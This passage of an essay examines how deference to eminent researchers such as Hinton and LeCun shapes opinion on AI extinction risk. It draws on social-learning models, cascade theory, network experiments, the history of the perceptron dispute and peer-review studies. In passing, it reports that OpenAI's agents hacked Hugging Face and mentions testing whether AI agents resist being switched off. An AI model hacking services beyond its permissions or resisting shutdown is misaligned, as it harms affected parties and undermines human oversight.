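$$s = 0.9\,s + 0.5\,(1-s), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s = \tfrac{5}{6}$$

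The colleagues share the remaining sixth, or 1/54 each. If the star starts at 20% and the others at 2%, their opinions develop like this:

| Round | Star | Each colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 11% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 16.0% |
| Final | 17% | 17% |

A plain average of the ten starting opinions is only 3.8%. The same thing happens when the star is less worried than the others. If the star starts at 0% and the others at 10%, the group settles at about 1.7%, while the plain average is 9%.

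The colleagues gave the star only half their weight, but the star ended up with five-sixths of the influence because the colleagues counted the star's opinion again in every round. After the first round, the half they kept for "their own" view already contained the star's view, and they didn't correct for this.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when people who average in this way will find the truth. They assumed that each person's starting opinion equals the truth plus an independent random error that averages zero, so the errors should cancel out in a large group. They proved that the group's final belief converges on the truth as the group grows if, and only if, the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero. If one person keeps a fixed share of the influence, that person's error remains in the group's final belief, however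 many others join.

The ten researchers fail this test, and hiring more of them would not help. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, which has the same structure, the leader's influence is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of attention that each follower gives the leader and *b* is the share that the leader gives to the followers as a group. Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters. The size of the group doesn't appear in the formula, so a star with a thousand such colleagues would still have five-sixths of the influence. If colleagues give the star only 1% of their attention and the star gives them 0.1% in total, the star's influence is 91%. In the original example, a star who gave colleagues half of their own attention would have an influence of one half.

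A leader doesn't need a large direct audience to influence a group. In another of their examples, people stand in a line, and each gives 90% of their attention to the person in front and 10% to the person behind. The person at the front gives the 90% to themselves. In a long line, that person ends up with about 89% of the influence, although only one other person hears them directly. Asking people whom they listen to would therefore not be enough to trace where a field's opinions come from.

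Golub and Jackson also showed that how quickly a group agrees does not determine how accurate it is. A group agrees at once if everyone listens only to one person or if everyone listens equally to everybody, but in a large group only the second kind of agreement is reliable. A field's quick acceptance of an eminent researcher's view therefore does not show that the view is right.

### When a star deserves the weight

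Golub and Jackson make an exception for leaders whose information "dominates that of the rest of society". The example of the ten researchers shows how demanding that condition is. When errors are independent, the most accurate way to combine estimates is to weight each one by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The star has 45 times the influence of each colleague, and that weight is exactly right only if the star's estimate is 45 times as precise, with a typical error about a seventh of a colleague's.

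Deferring too much can still be better than not deferring at all. In this example, the group's final belief is more accurate than a plain average of the starting opinions if the star is at least eight times as precise as each colleague. But if the star is no more precise than the others, it is less accurate than the average of any two starting opinions.

Nobody knows how precise Hinton or LeCun is about extinction, since neither has a record of similar forecasts that anyone could score.

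Having famous people on both sides of an argument may only partly protect a group from any one star's errors. Suppose that two of the ten researchers are stars, one starting at 20% and the other at 0%, and that the other eight start at 2%. Each of the eight gives a quarter of their attention to each star and keeps half for their own view, while the stars ignore each other and otherwise behave as before. The group settles at about 8.7%. The stars' errors partly cancel out, but the result is still close to the midpoint of the two stars' starting beliefs and far from the 2% that most of the group believed.

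The model leaves out the fact that people stop listening to someone who keeps getting things wrong. People may also share a bias, perhaps from the same training or the same science fiction, and then even equal weights would not lead them to the truth. DeGroot's model also predicts that people who listen to each other will eventually agree, but researchers on AI risk still disagree. Golub and Jackson note that split or insular groups agree slowly, which might partly explain this, but people on each side may also have heard the other's arguments and rejected them.

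### Copying decisions

In DeGroot's model, people tell each other exactly what they think. But people often see only what others do, such as whether a colleague has signed a letter or taken a job in AI safety. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how reasonable people can then all make the same mistake.

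Suppose people decide one after another whether to accept a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each has a private piece of evidence, or signal, that is right 70% of the time, and can see the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. The first person follows their own signal. If the first two people accept the claim, a third whose signal points the other way should still accept, because two acceptances outweigh one contrary signal. The fourth person knows the third would have accepted either way, so they learn nothing from that decision and face the same choice as the third. This starts an informational cascade, in which everyone copies the earlier decisions and nobody's own evidence reaches anyone else.

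The first two signals are both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and everyone who comes later then copies the mistake. Wrong cascades are more common in Bikhchandani and colleagues' version, where a second person whose signal contradicts the first person's decision tosses a coin. In 21% of cases the first signal is wrong and the second is right, and the second person copies the mistake in half of them. This adds 10.5 percentage points, so a wrong cascade starts after only two people 19.5% of the time. In the long run the figure is about 25%. A person acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so even an endless line of people does only slightly better. If 101 of them pooled their signals and took a majority vote, they would almost never be wrong.

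A group depends even more on one person when its best-informed member decides first. The second person then does best to copy, and so does everyone after that, so the group uses only the first person's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that everyone from the third person onwards would be better off if the first were slightly less informed than the others rather than slightly more, because the second person would then use their own evidence. It may therefore be best for experts to decide last, but Bikhchandani and colleagues found it hard to see how this order would arise by itself, since experts have the least to gain from waiting.

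Cascades are also fragile because they depend on the evidence of the first few people. A small amount of new public evidence can break one, even if millions have joined it. In a simulation with signals that were right 75% of the time, the 1,000th person was in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rose to 98% when about ten pieces of evidence became public along the way. An opinion on AI risk that spread by copying could therefore collapse quickly, but only if everyone interpreted the new evidence the same way. Hinton and LeCun drew opposite conclusions when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

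### Learning from results

In the averaging and cascade models, all the evidence exists at the start. In practice, scientists keep producing more evidence, and what they produce depends on which ideas they think are worth testing.

In *Learning from Neighbours*, Bala and Goyal (1998) study this situation using an endless row of people who choose between an old method that works half the time and a new one that is in fact better. Everyone can see their own results, those of the person on either side, and those of the same five people, called the "royal family". At first everyone mildly favours the new method and tries it. If all five royals have bad luck in the first round, everyone sees five failures against at most three successes nearby and returns to the old method. Nobody is then using the new method, so no results appear that could correct the mistake.

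If the new method works 60% of the time, all five royals fail together about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), and the mistake becomes permanent as long as nobody was more than about 69% confident at the start. This risk is small, but Bala and Goyal proved that it would be zero without the royal family. Everybody sees the royals' results, so a run of bad luck among them misleads the whole group, even though they don't block anyone or argue for their view. Better reasoning might not prevent this, since Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) found that a royal family can prevent learning even among people who reason flawlessly and plan ahead.

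Kevin Zollman asked whether this also happens in groups of realistic size. He begins with four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists test it, and both get slightly discouraging results by chance. Once all four have seen both results, even the most hopeful researcher is down to 46%, and they abandon a treatment that was superior. If she had not seen the other optimist's result, she would have been at 56% and run another test.

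*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulated small groups arranged in three ways. In a ring, each person sees the results of only the two people beside them. A wheel is a ring with one added person whose results everyone sees. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. The rings found the better method most often, followed by the wheels and then the complete networks. The complete networks were fastest, followed by the wheels and then the rings. In sparse networks, a run of misleading results reaches only a few people, so someone elsewhere keeps testing the better method.

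The complete network has no star, yet it did worse than the wheel. When Zollman examined every possible network of up to six people, the density of connections predicted failure, but inequality in the number of connections did not. These results suggest that removing a famous researcher's special position would not help if everyone then read the same results at the same time.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations under a wider range of conditions for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that sparse networks rarely had much of an advantage. Zollman had given the two methods nearly equal success rates, 50% and 50.1%. In groups of ten, the ring's lead was under two percentage points once the better method worked 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from sparse networks. With 100 people and Zollman's original rates,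 complete networks reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and rings 100%, but the rings took an average of 1,977 rounds and the complete networks only 20.

So isolation helps only where learning is hard, because there are few researchers, little data and only a slight difference between the options. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think other remedies are better, such as researchers who stubbornly test unpopular ideas, or stricter standards for how much data is enough. But they agree with Zollman that a community needs a period of disagreement before it settles. They also quote the philosopher Michael Strevens, who drew on Zollman's work to suggest that scientists might do better to know less about each other's beliefs if "a few authoritative pronouncements would stifle much-needed diversity".

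Parts of AI safety research probably fall in the difficult range. If a few well-known laboratories reported poor results from a promising way of controlling AI systems, other researchers might abandon it too soon. The model fits the question of extinction less well, since nobody can run repeated trials and count the outcomes.

### What people do in experiments

Several groups of researchers have tested these rules, since real people may not follow them. In experiments by the sociologist Damon Centola, groups whose members were equally influential became more accurate by talking to each other, according to Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without ‘Opinion Leaders’* (2017). The less accurate people changed their views more than the more accurate ones did, so the group moved towards the truth.

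*Learning in Networks* (2023) describes an experiment in which people guessed an unknown fact from a private signal and then revised their guesses after seeing their neighbours'. The experiment used three 40-person networks that imitated features of real social life. The network with a royal family was the most likely to get stuck on a wrong consensus, as DeGroot's model predicts.

Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, also found that groups did poorly when one person was at the centre, but for a different reason. They put 18 people in each network and asked them to guess whether a computer had picked white or blue, using signals that were right 70% of the time. Participants changed their minds too little. The person at the centre stuck with their own signal even when most neighbours disagreed, and the others failed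 to copy that person, who had seen more guesses than they had. As a result, these networks did no better even when more participants had received correct signals.

Agranov and colleagues then ran one of the networks again without giving the central person a signal, and told all the participants. The group did better, and others became more willing to copy the central person. The change eliminated more than 70% of the errors that central people had made when their own signal had put them in the minority. Someone who collects opinions without holding a strong one may be a better guide than an expert committed to a position.

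Neither DeGroot's model nor perfect reasoning fitted Agranov and colleagues' data, so the five-sixths in the worked example is not a forecast for any real group. The participants in these experiments were also strangers paid to guess colours, and none of them was famous or had a career that depended on agreeing.

### Whether to defer

The case for deferring is strong. Nobody has the thorough knowledge of machine learning, computer security, economics and politics needed to judge the risk of extinction unaided. Some people know more than others, and anyone who ignores the better informed will usually be wrong more often. The participants in Agranov and colleagues' experiment would have done better if they had deferred more to well-informed neighbours. Zollman (2010) found in a model that conformity makes groups more reliable in some contexts, and that even where it does harm, some ways of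 reducing it don't help.

Insular groups of experts have advantages too. *Testimonial Norms*, a study of rules for deciding whom to believe, finds that most of them work about equally well as long as people understand each other. When people sometimes misunderstand each other, scientists who talk mainly to experts in their own field make discoveries faster, but their results reach everyone else less accurately. The same could happen with warnings about AI, since people repeating Christiano's warning could easily leave out the condition he attached to it.

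The case against deferring is mostly that it harms the group. In a cascade, each person who copies others makes the best decision available to them, but withholds their own evidence from everyone who decides later. A junior researcher who notices a flaw in an argument by Hinton or LeCun may be right to think that the senior researcher is more likely to be correct. But if the junior researcher therefore says nothing, others can't learn about the flaw from them.

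The reliability of deference also depends on which expert a person chooses. Equally eminent people disagree about AI risk, so a newcomer who defers to the first laureate they hear is choosing a position more or less by chance.

### Borrowed forecasts among alignment researchers

The best-documented deference in the alignment community concerns timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing most human work. Clarke (2022) wrote *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety. Clarke suspected that few people who quoted timelines had worked them out for themselves. Everyone might be treating everyone else's view as independent when it all "stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". They would then be too confident because they would overestimate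 how much evidence they had. Clarke thought discussions of p(doom) might have the same problem.

Clarke also asked readers whom they deferred to, and 91 users of the forum and the related site LessWrong answered. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a long report on timelines, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The list overstates the variety of views, since Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano relied on similar assumptions. None of the five researchers named had won a Turing Award, so the community was following its own leading figures rather than the wider field's.

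The respondents were volunteers, and some may have wanted to appear independent. They ranked the people they deferred to but didn't say how much weight they gave each one, so nobody can use their answers to fill in DeGroot's table. The survey also took place before Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023, which may have changed whom people defer to.

In a reply to Clarke's post, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said they knew many smart people who thought so. He spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but anyone who had counted a dozen separate forecasters would have badly overestimated the strength of the evidence.

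A user called Emrik argued that people often defer without noticing. Someone may hear that advanced AI is a certain number of years away for some technical reasons, and think the reasons persuaded them when it was their trust in the speaker. Clarke admitted to having done this "loads". Emrik had read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015 and found the argument for dangerous AI sensible, but was "mostly deferring" to him because he seemed so much smarter on these subjects.

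Emrik also pointed out that experts on a question often believed a particular answer before they studied it. About 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of philosophers in general, probably in part because believers are more likely to choose that subject. People who expect AI to be catastrophic are likewise more likely to take up alignment research, and people who expect it to be safe may be more willing to build it. The average opinion of either group therefore partly reflects who chose to join it.

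In another reply, Geoffrey Miller described the opposite habit, which he called anti-deference. If Marcus argues that current methods can't produce human-level AI, safety researchers who don't take him seriously might become even more confident that it is coming soon. They would be giving him negative weight, which DeGroot's model doesn't allow. Anti-deference can be as thoughtless as following a leader, since a critic's unpopularity isn't evidence against the argument.

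All of this evidence comes from the alignment community's discussions of itself. Nobody seems to have asked AI researchers who dismiss the risk whether they reached that view on their own or took it from LeCun. The alignment community looks more deferential partly because its members have been more willing to discuss their deference.

### Why repeated figures are not independent evidence

Suppose everyone would put the risk of catastrophe at 2% before looking into it. One person then studies the evidence and arrives at 20%. This raises the odds from 1:49 to 1:4, so the evidence multiplied them by about 12. If a second person studies completely separate evidence and also arrives at 20%, a listener who trusts them both should multiply the odds by 12 again, reaching a probability of about 75%. A third such person would raise it to 97%. But if the second and third people merely repeated what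 the first told them, the listener's estimate should stay at 20%.

Three people who all say "20%" might therefore justify a belief of 20% or of 97%, depending on where they got the number. Most real cases lie in between, because people read the same papers and try the same chatbots. If the errors in their estimates have a correlation of 0.5, ten or even a thousand forecasts are less informative than two independent ones. Likewise, if a hundred engineers aren't worried because LeCun isn't worried, their views add no evidence beyond his opinion.

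Lists of famous people's p(doom) figures are limited evidence because the figures may not be independent. Hubinger and Amodei work at the same company, and both have had years to absorb the arguments of Yudkowsky and Christiano. Surveys of researchers collect many more answers, but they have the same problem if respondents borrowed their answers from the same few people.

Clarke's remedy was for people to say whom they are deferring to whenever they quote a timeline, or to admit that they don't know whom to trust. A more thorough version is to keep two estimates, one based only on your own reasoning and one that also accounts for what others think. You can then act on the second but tell your colleagues the first, which gives them new information. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, another forum post, came close to this. The commenter put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research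 at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, and added that deferring to other experts did not lengthen these timelines by much. But few people keep the two estimates separate for long, because, as Emrik warned, they "bleed into each other over time".

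## The dispute over neural networks as an earlier case within AI

AI researchers have already had one long dispute over the direction of their field, which is now over. From the late 1960s, most of them considered neural networks a dead end, partly because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading figures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued that they were. That view turned out to be wrong, so historians can ask how much its proponents' standing helped it survive. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991) gives the fullest answer in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, which reconstructs the dispute from interviews with people on both sides.

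### Rosenblatt's perceptron

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort images. The US Office of Naval Research funded it. His Mark 1 machine had a 20 by 20 grid of light sensors, 512 "association units" with fixed connections to the sensors, and eight output units. Only the connections into the output units could change, so researchers call it a single-layer network. An output unit multiplied each incoming signal by the connection's strength, or weight, added the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. After a wrong answer, a simple rule adjusted the weights. If any set of weights could do the task, this rule was certain to find one after a finite number of corrections.

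In July 1958 Rosenblatt showed the press a simulated perceptron. It learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field, and was correct 97 times out of 100. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped, so it could not recognise a square that had moved elsewhere on the grid. Rosenblatt openly admitted such limits, and in 1962 he published a list of fifteen unsolved problems.

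Rosenblatt's opponents favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols, as in logic or chess. Their best-known spokesman was Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt and had worked on neural networks before giving them up. In 1969, the year he won the Turing Award, Minsky and the mathematician Papert published *Perceptrons*, a study of what these machines could and could not do. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky had been trying to stop money and effort from going to misleading projects.

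### The theorem and the conjecture

The simplest task that defeats a single layer is the exclusive-or function. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should give 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose an output unit has weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and fires when the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than a threshold θ. The four possible inputs then impose four conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0)\to 0:&\quad 0 \le \theta\\
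(1,0)\to 1:&\quad w_1 > \theta\\
(0,1)\to 1:&\quad w_2 > \theta\\
(1,1)\to 0:&\quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
\end{aligned}
$$

Both weights are greater than θ, so their sum is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so the sum is also greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and receives each input with a weight of 1, so it fires only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives each input with a weight of 1 and the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2. If only one input is 1, the output unit's total is 1 and it fires. If both are 1, its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it doesn't fire.

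Researchers already knew this, and J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or as an example in a 1961 review. Minsky and Papert proved more general limits on machines whose association units each receive input from only part of the grid. A perceptron can determine whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one unit is connected to every point, however large the grid. Exclusive-or is the two-point case of this problem. Determining whether a figure is all in one piece also requires units connected to more and more points as the grid grows. The perceptron was attractive because it combined many small, local observations, but it cannot do these tasks efficiently that way.

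Minsky and Papert's theorems are still true, but none of them showed that networks with several adjustable layers would fail. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to such networks, and offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They presented this as a conjecture and called it an important problem for others to settle. Many readers missed the distinction, and Papert later complained that AI researchers had treated the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad".

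### Did the book end the funding?

In the usual story, *Perceptrons* ended the funding for neural networks. Minsky encouraged this version in 1981, when he told a journalist that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

By Olazaran's account, two of the three main American groups had left neural networks before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, which doesn't fit the story that the book drove researchers out of the field. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University tried hard to train networks with several layers but never found a general rule for adjusting them. Around 1965 Widrow turned to antennas that could adapt to interference, where his single-layer method worked very well. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute had the same trouble with training and was running out of money. In 1966 it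 started building a robot called Shakey using symbolic methods, and hired one of Minsky's former students to teach the group the programming language it needed.

Rosenblatt continued his research, but he was already short of money. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding "well before" the book. Denicoff's office typically had $40,000 or $50,000 to give. ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, could spend millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI. By one estimate, ARPA provided about three-quarters of US funding for AI between 1964 and 1974. Growth in US science budgets had also slowed from 1965. Then the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget restricted the Pentagon to research with direct military relevance, and a Cornell University colleague of Rosenblatt's blamed it for the loss of his remaining grants.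 The amendment and the book came so close together that their effects on those grants are hard to separate. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

Limited computers were another obstacle. The main centres of symbolic AI had the best access to large digital machines, which carried out one operation at a time and were poorly suited to simulating networks. But this may not explain why nobody trained a network with several layers. Papert pointed out that the experiments that revived neural networks in the 1980s ran on small computers and could have been done in 1970 "with ease". He meant this as a criticism of the experiments, but it also implies that the lack of a training method held researchers back in 1970 more than their computers did.

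Minsky's standing may still have mattered, because he had been attacking perceptrons in public since the late 1950s. Rosen recalled that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". He also said that selling the robot to ARPA took 18 months to two years, partly because some people there disliked perceptrons and knew his group had worked on them. The book came too late to drive these groups out, but Minsky and Papert's opinions had been circulating for years.

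Around 1970, Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, was working on a way to calculate how much each part of a complicated system contributes to its errors, which researchers needed to train networks with several layers. By his account, his thesis committee told him to talk to someone reputable, so he went to Minsky, who considered the idea unpromising. Werbos eventually applied the method to political forecasting in his 1974 thesis. Minsky later told Olazaran that he remembered the idea and had not thought it practical, because it learned slowly and such methods usually got stuck on poor solutions. These objections were reasonable, but Werbos had no standing of his own and needed the support of an eminent researcher, and the one he asked had already judged this line of work sterile.

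Olazaran's evidence has weaknesses. He did many of his interviews in 1989, when neural networks were popular again and both sides had reason to make their own part look better. He also belonged to a school of sociology whose members refuse to explain the end of a scientific dispute by saying that one side had the better case, so he may give too little weight to the technical failures that Widrow and Rosen described to him. His later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996), attributed the verdict on neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI, with its own authority structure and system for allocating resources. It seems safer to draw the more modest conclusion that neural networks were in real trouble by 1965, and that Minsky and Papert's authority helped turn a temporary failure into a judgment that few people wanted to reconsider.

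### The researchers who kept going

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method of training several layers, called backpropagation. An output unit's error is easy to find, since it is the difference between the answer it gave and the right one. A hidden unit has no right answer to compare with. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams replaced the perceptron's all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that they could calculate how a small change in any weight would affect the final error. The network first produces an answer, and the errors then travel backwards through its connections. In a simple version, the error assigned to hidden unit *j* is

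$$\delta_j = o_j(1-o_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k$$

Here *o*ⱼ is the unit's output, between 0 and 1, and *o*ⱼ(1 − *o*ⱼ) is the slope of the curve at that point. The sum multiplies the error of each unit *k* that receives a signal from *j* by the weight of the connection, then adds the results. Errors in the units that a hidden unit influences most therefore count most toward its own error. Each weight then changes in proportion to the signal sent through its connection and the error of the unit that receives it, and the process repeats, often many thousands of times.

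Yann LeCun in France and David Parker in the United States had described similar methods in 1985. None of these methods had a guarantee of success like the perceptron's. Minsky and Papert stood by their criticism in the 1988 edition of their book, and Papert objected, with some justification, that researchers had tested the new networks only on "toy-sized problems". A senior official at ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, conceded that existing theory could not support the belief that large networks would do well on large problems, and called the agency's new programme a gamble. A study for DARPA had suggested spending $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million for 28 months.

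Neural networks fell out of favour again in the 1990s, when other statistical methods did better on many tasks. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which had made Hinton a fellow in 1987, was among the places that continued to support them. As Sandusky (2024) recounts in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on neural computation in 2004, and Hinton led it for ten years. LeCun was an early member. The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 students, and more than 2,700 people have attended since.

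Sandusky was writing for CIFAR, which has an interest in emphasising its own foresight. Still, three researchers who now disagree in public about extinction once defended an unpopular method together in one small programme. Authority can protect a minority from the rest of its field as well as silence it, and Hinton's standing probably helped here. He already had a reputation from the 1980s and a post at the University of Toronto, while Werbos had neither when he approached Minsky.

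The minority of researchers who worked on neural networks still faced resistance from reviewers. In the early 2010s the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

Attitudes changed with ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students released in 2009. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, few people paid attention to the collection at first, and people doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many images. In ImageNet's annual contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a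 deep neural network they had trained on graphics processors. All five of its guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry. Google bought Hinton's start-up the following year, according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

### What ended the dispute

Planck's principle does not explain this outcome. Minsky and Papert both lived until 2016, more than three years after the ImageNet result. Rosenblatt, on the other side of the dispute, died early, and neural networks had their leanest years after his death.

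Persuasion doesn't explain much either, at least among the leading opponents. At a neural network conference in 1988, Minsky joked that everybody seemed to think he was the devil, and then repeated his criticisms. The 1980s revival relied mostly on new people. In a 1990 survey of neural network researchers, which Olazaran cites, about 34% came from electrical engineering, 19% from the physical sciences and only 18% from computer science. Most respondents had entered the field in the late 1980s. They resemble the outsiders who moved into medical subfields after an eminent scientist died, except that Minsky was still alive.

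The two camps may never have fully merged. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) mapped how often authors were cited together in 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence. The 100 most cited authors fell into two clusters. This could mean that neural network researchers built their own literature and outgrew their opponents without converting them.

In computer vision, the public benchmark probably did the most to settle the dispute. Researchers had accepted the contest before they knew who would win. Every team used the same photographs, so researchers could compare the scores without having to trust Hinton.

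The dispute of the 1960s had no test that both camps accepted. Minsky and Papert judged perceptrons by whether they could tell an odd number of points from an even one or recognise a connected figure. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied that people can't do these things at a glance either, since nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. He thought a machine meant to imitate human perception should be allowed the same failures. Because each camp chose its own test, the results could not settle the dispute, and funders had to decide whose judgement to trust.

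Benchmarks don't remove the influence of famous names entirely. Now that neural networks have prevailed, their best-known advocates also write the field's official history. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio take too much credit. His *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* objected to their *Nature* article on the history of deep learning, which treated the 2012 contest as the turning point. A neural network had already won a contest for recognising traffic signs in 2011, and another had set a record for reading handwritten digits in 2010. The 2012 result may have attracted more attention because the task was harder and the margin was so large, or because Hinton was involved.

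The network that set the digit record used backpropagation, which was more than twenty years old by then, and Schmidhuber concluded that better use of modern hardware had mattered more than better algorithms. If so, most of the delay between 1986 and 2012 came from waiting for faster processors and larger datasets, which no change of opinion could have supplied at once. Authority is a more plausible cause of the earlier delay, particularly the twelve years between Werbos's thesis and the 1986 paper, though it is impossible to say how many of those years were due to Minsky and Papert's opinion.

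### What past vindication is worth

Hinton's admirers can now argue that he was right about neural networks when most of the field thought he was wrong, and that people should therefore listen to him about extinction. Sandusky doesn't make this argument outright, but follows Hinton from the years of scepticism to the Nobel Prize and then to his appeal for more research on keeping AI under control. Hinton's record does count for something, because it shows that he can defend an unpopular view for good reasons and that a confident majority in AI can be badly mistaken.

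But LeCun has much the same record. He developed his own version of backpropagation, kept working on neural networks while they were out of fashion, and had a paper rejected for using them. An outsider can't use this record, or their shared Turing Award, to decide which of them to trust about extinction.

People also remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget most of the others. By the late 1980s neural networks were fashionable again and Minsky and Papert were the ones dissenting, but their persistence didn't make them right.

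A researcher who was right about a method may also be wrong about a forecast. Hinton correctly believed that networks of simple units could learn to do remarkable things, but whether such systems will kill people also depends on what goals they acquire, how companies and governments behave, and how quickly everything happens. His record on timing is poor, as his change of mind in 2023 showed. In 1992 he had correctly predicted in *Scientific American* that many new uses for neural networks would become feasible "sooner or later", but he gave no date.

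Sceptics can take a different lesson from the same history, because many of its forecasts were extravagant. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though he denied having said it. Anyone who ignored such predictions at the time was right to. However, the 1958 reports about the perceptron also included predictions that machines would recognise people and instantly translate speech. The sceptics were right about Rosenblatt's machine and the next few decades, but wrong about where the idea would lead, since neural networks now do both.

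Minsky and Papert's theorem about single-layer perceptrons was correct, and it lent credibility to their mistaken guess about multilayer networks. This happened even though they called the guess an intuition and asked others to test it. In the debate over AI risk, Hinton's and LeCun's prizes can likewise lend credibility to their opposing opinions about extinction.

The dispute over extinction risk is harder to settle because it has no test comparable to ImageNet. A catastrophe would settle it too late to be of use, and a decade without one would provide little evidence. Suppose one person puts the risk at 15% over the next 30 years, spread evenly, and another puts it at zero. Even if the first person is right, there is about a 95% chance that the first ten years will pass without a catastrophe. An observer who initially gave the two views equal odds should therefore raise their confidence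 in the zero estimate only from 50% to about 51% after those ten years.

Smaller claims are easier to test, for example that AI agents resist being switched off or that developers catch dangerous behaviour early. Such a test could work as ImageNet did, but only if both sides agreed beforehand which results would count against them.

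## How famous names and closed circles affect which papers are read

Researchers choose what to read partly by who wrote it, which affects which experiments on AI risk can change their minds. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have much. A paper by Hinton or LeCun will probably have more readers than one by a doctoral student, but this wouldn't prove a Matthew effect, because the famous researcher's paper may be better. Experimenters separate the effect of the name from the quality of the paper by presenting the same paper under different names.

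### One manuscript under two names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith had won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations. Inoua, a research associate at the same university, had 42. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper and showed them Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Nobody had posted the paper online or presented it, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

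Smith's name made people more willing to review. Among those who answered, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named no author, and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

The main test used 313 reviewers who had all received an anonymous invitation and saw a name, if any, only on the manuscript. The name therefore could not affect who agreed to take part. Their recommendations were very different:

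| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Getting past this stage matters because the journal had recently published 93% of the papers it sent back for revision. Reviewers also gave the paper higher marks under Smith's name on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Huber and colleagues think reviewers assumed a laureate's paper would be good. They doubt reviewers were doing Smith a favour, because few would have known him and he never learned who they were.

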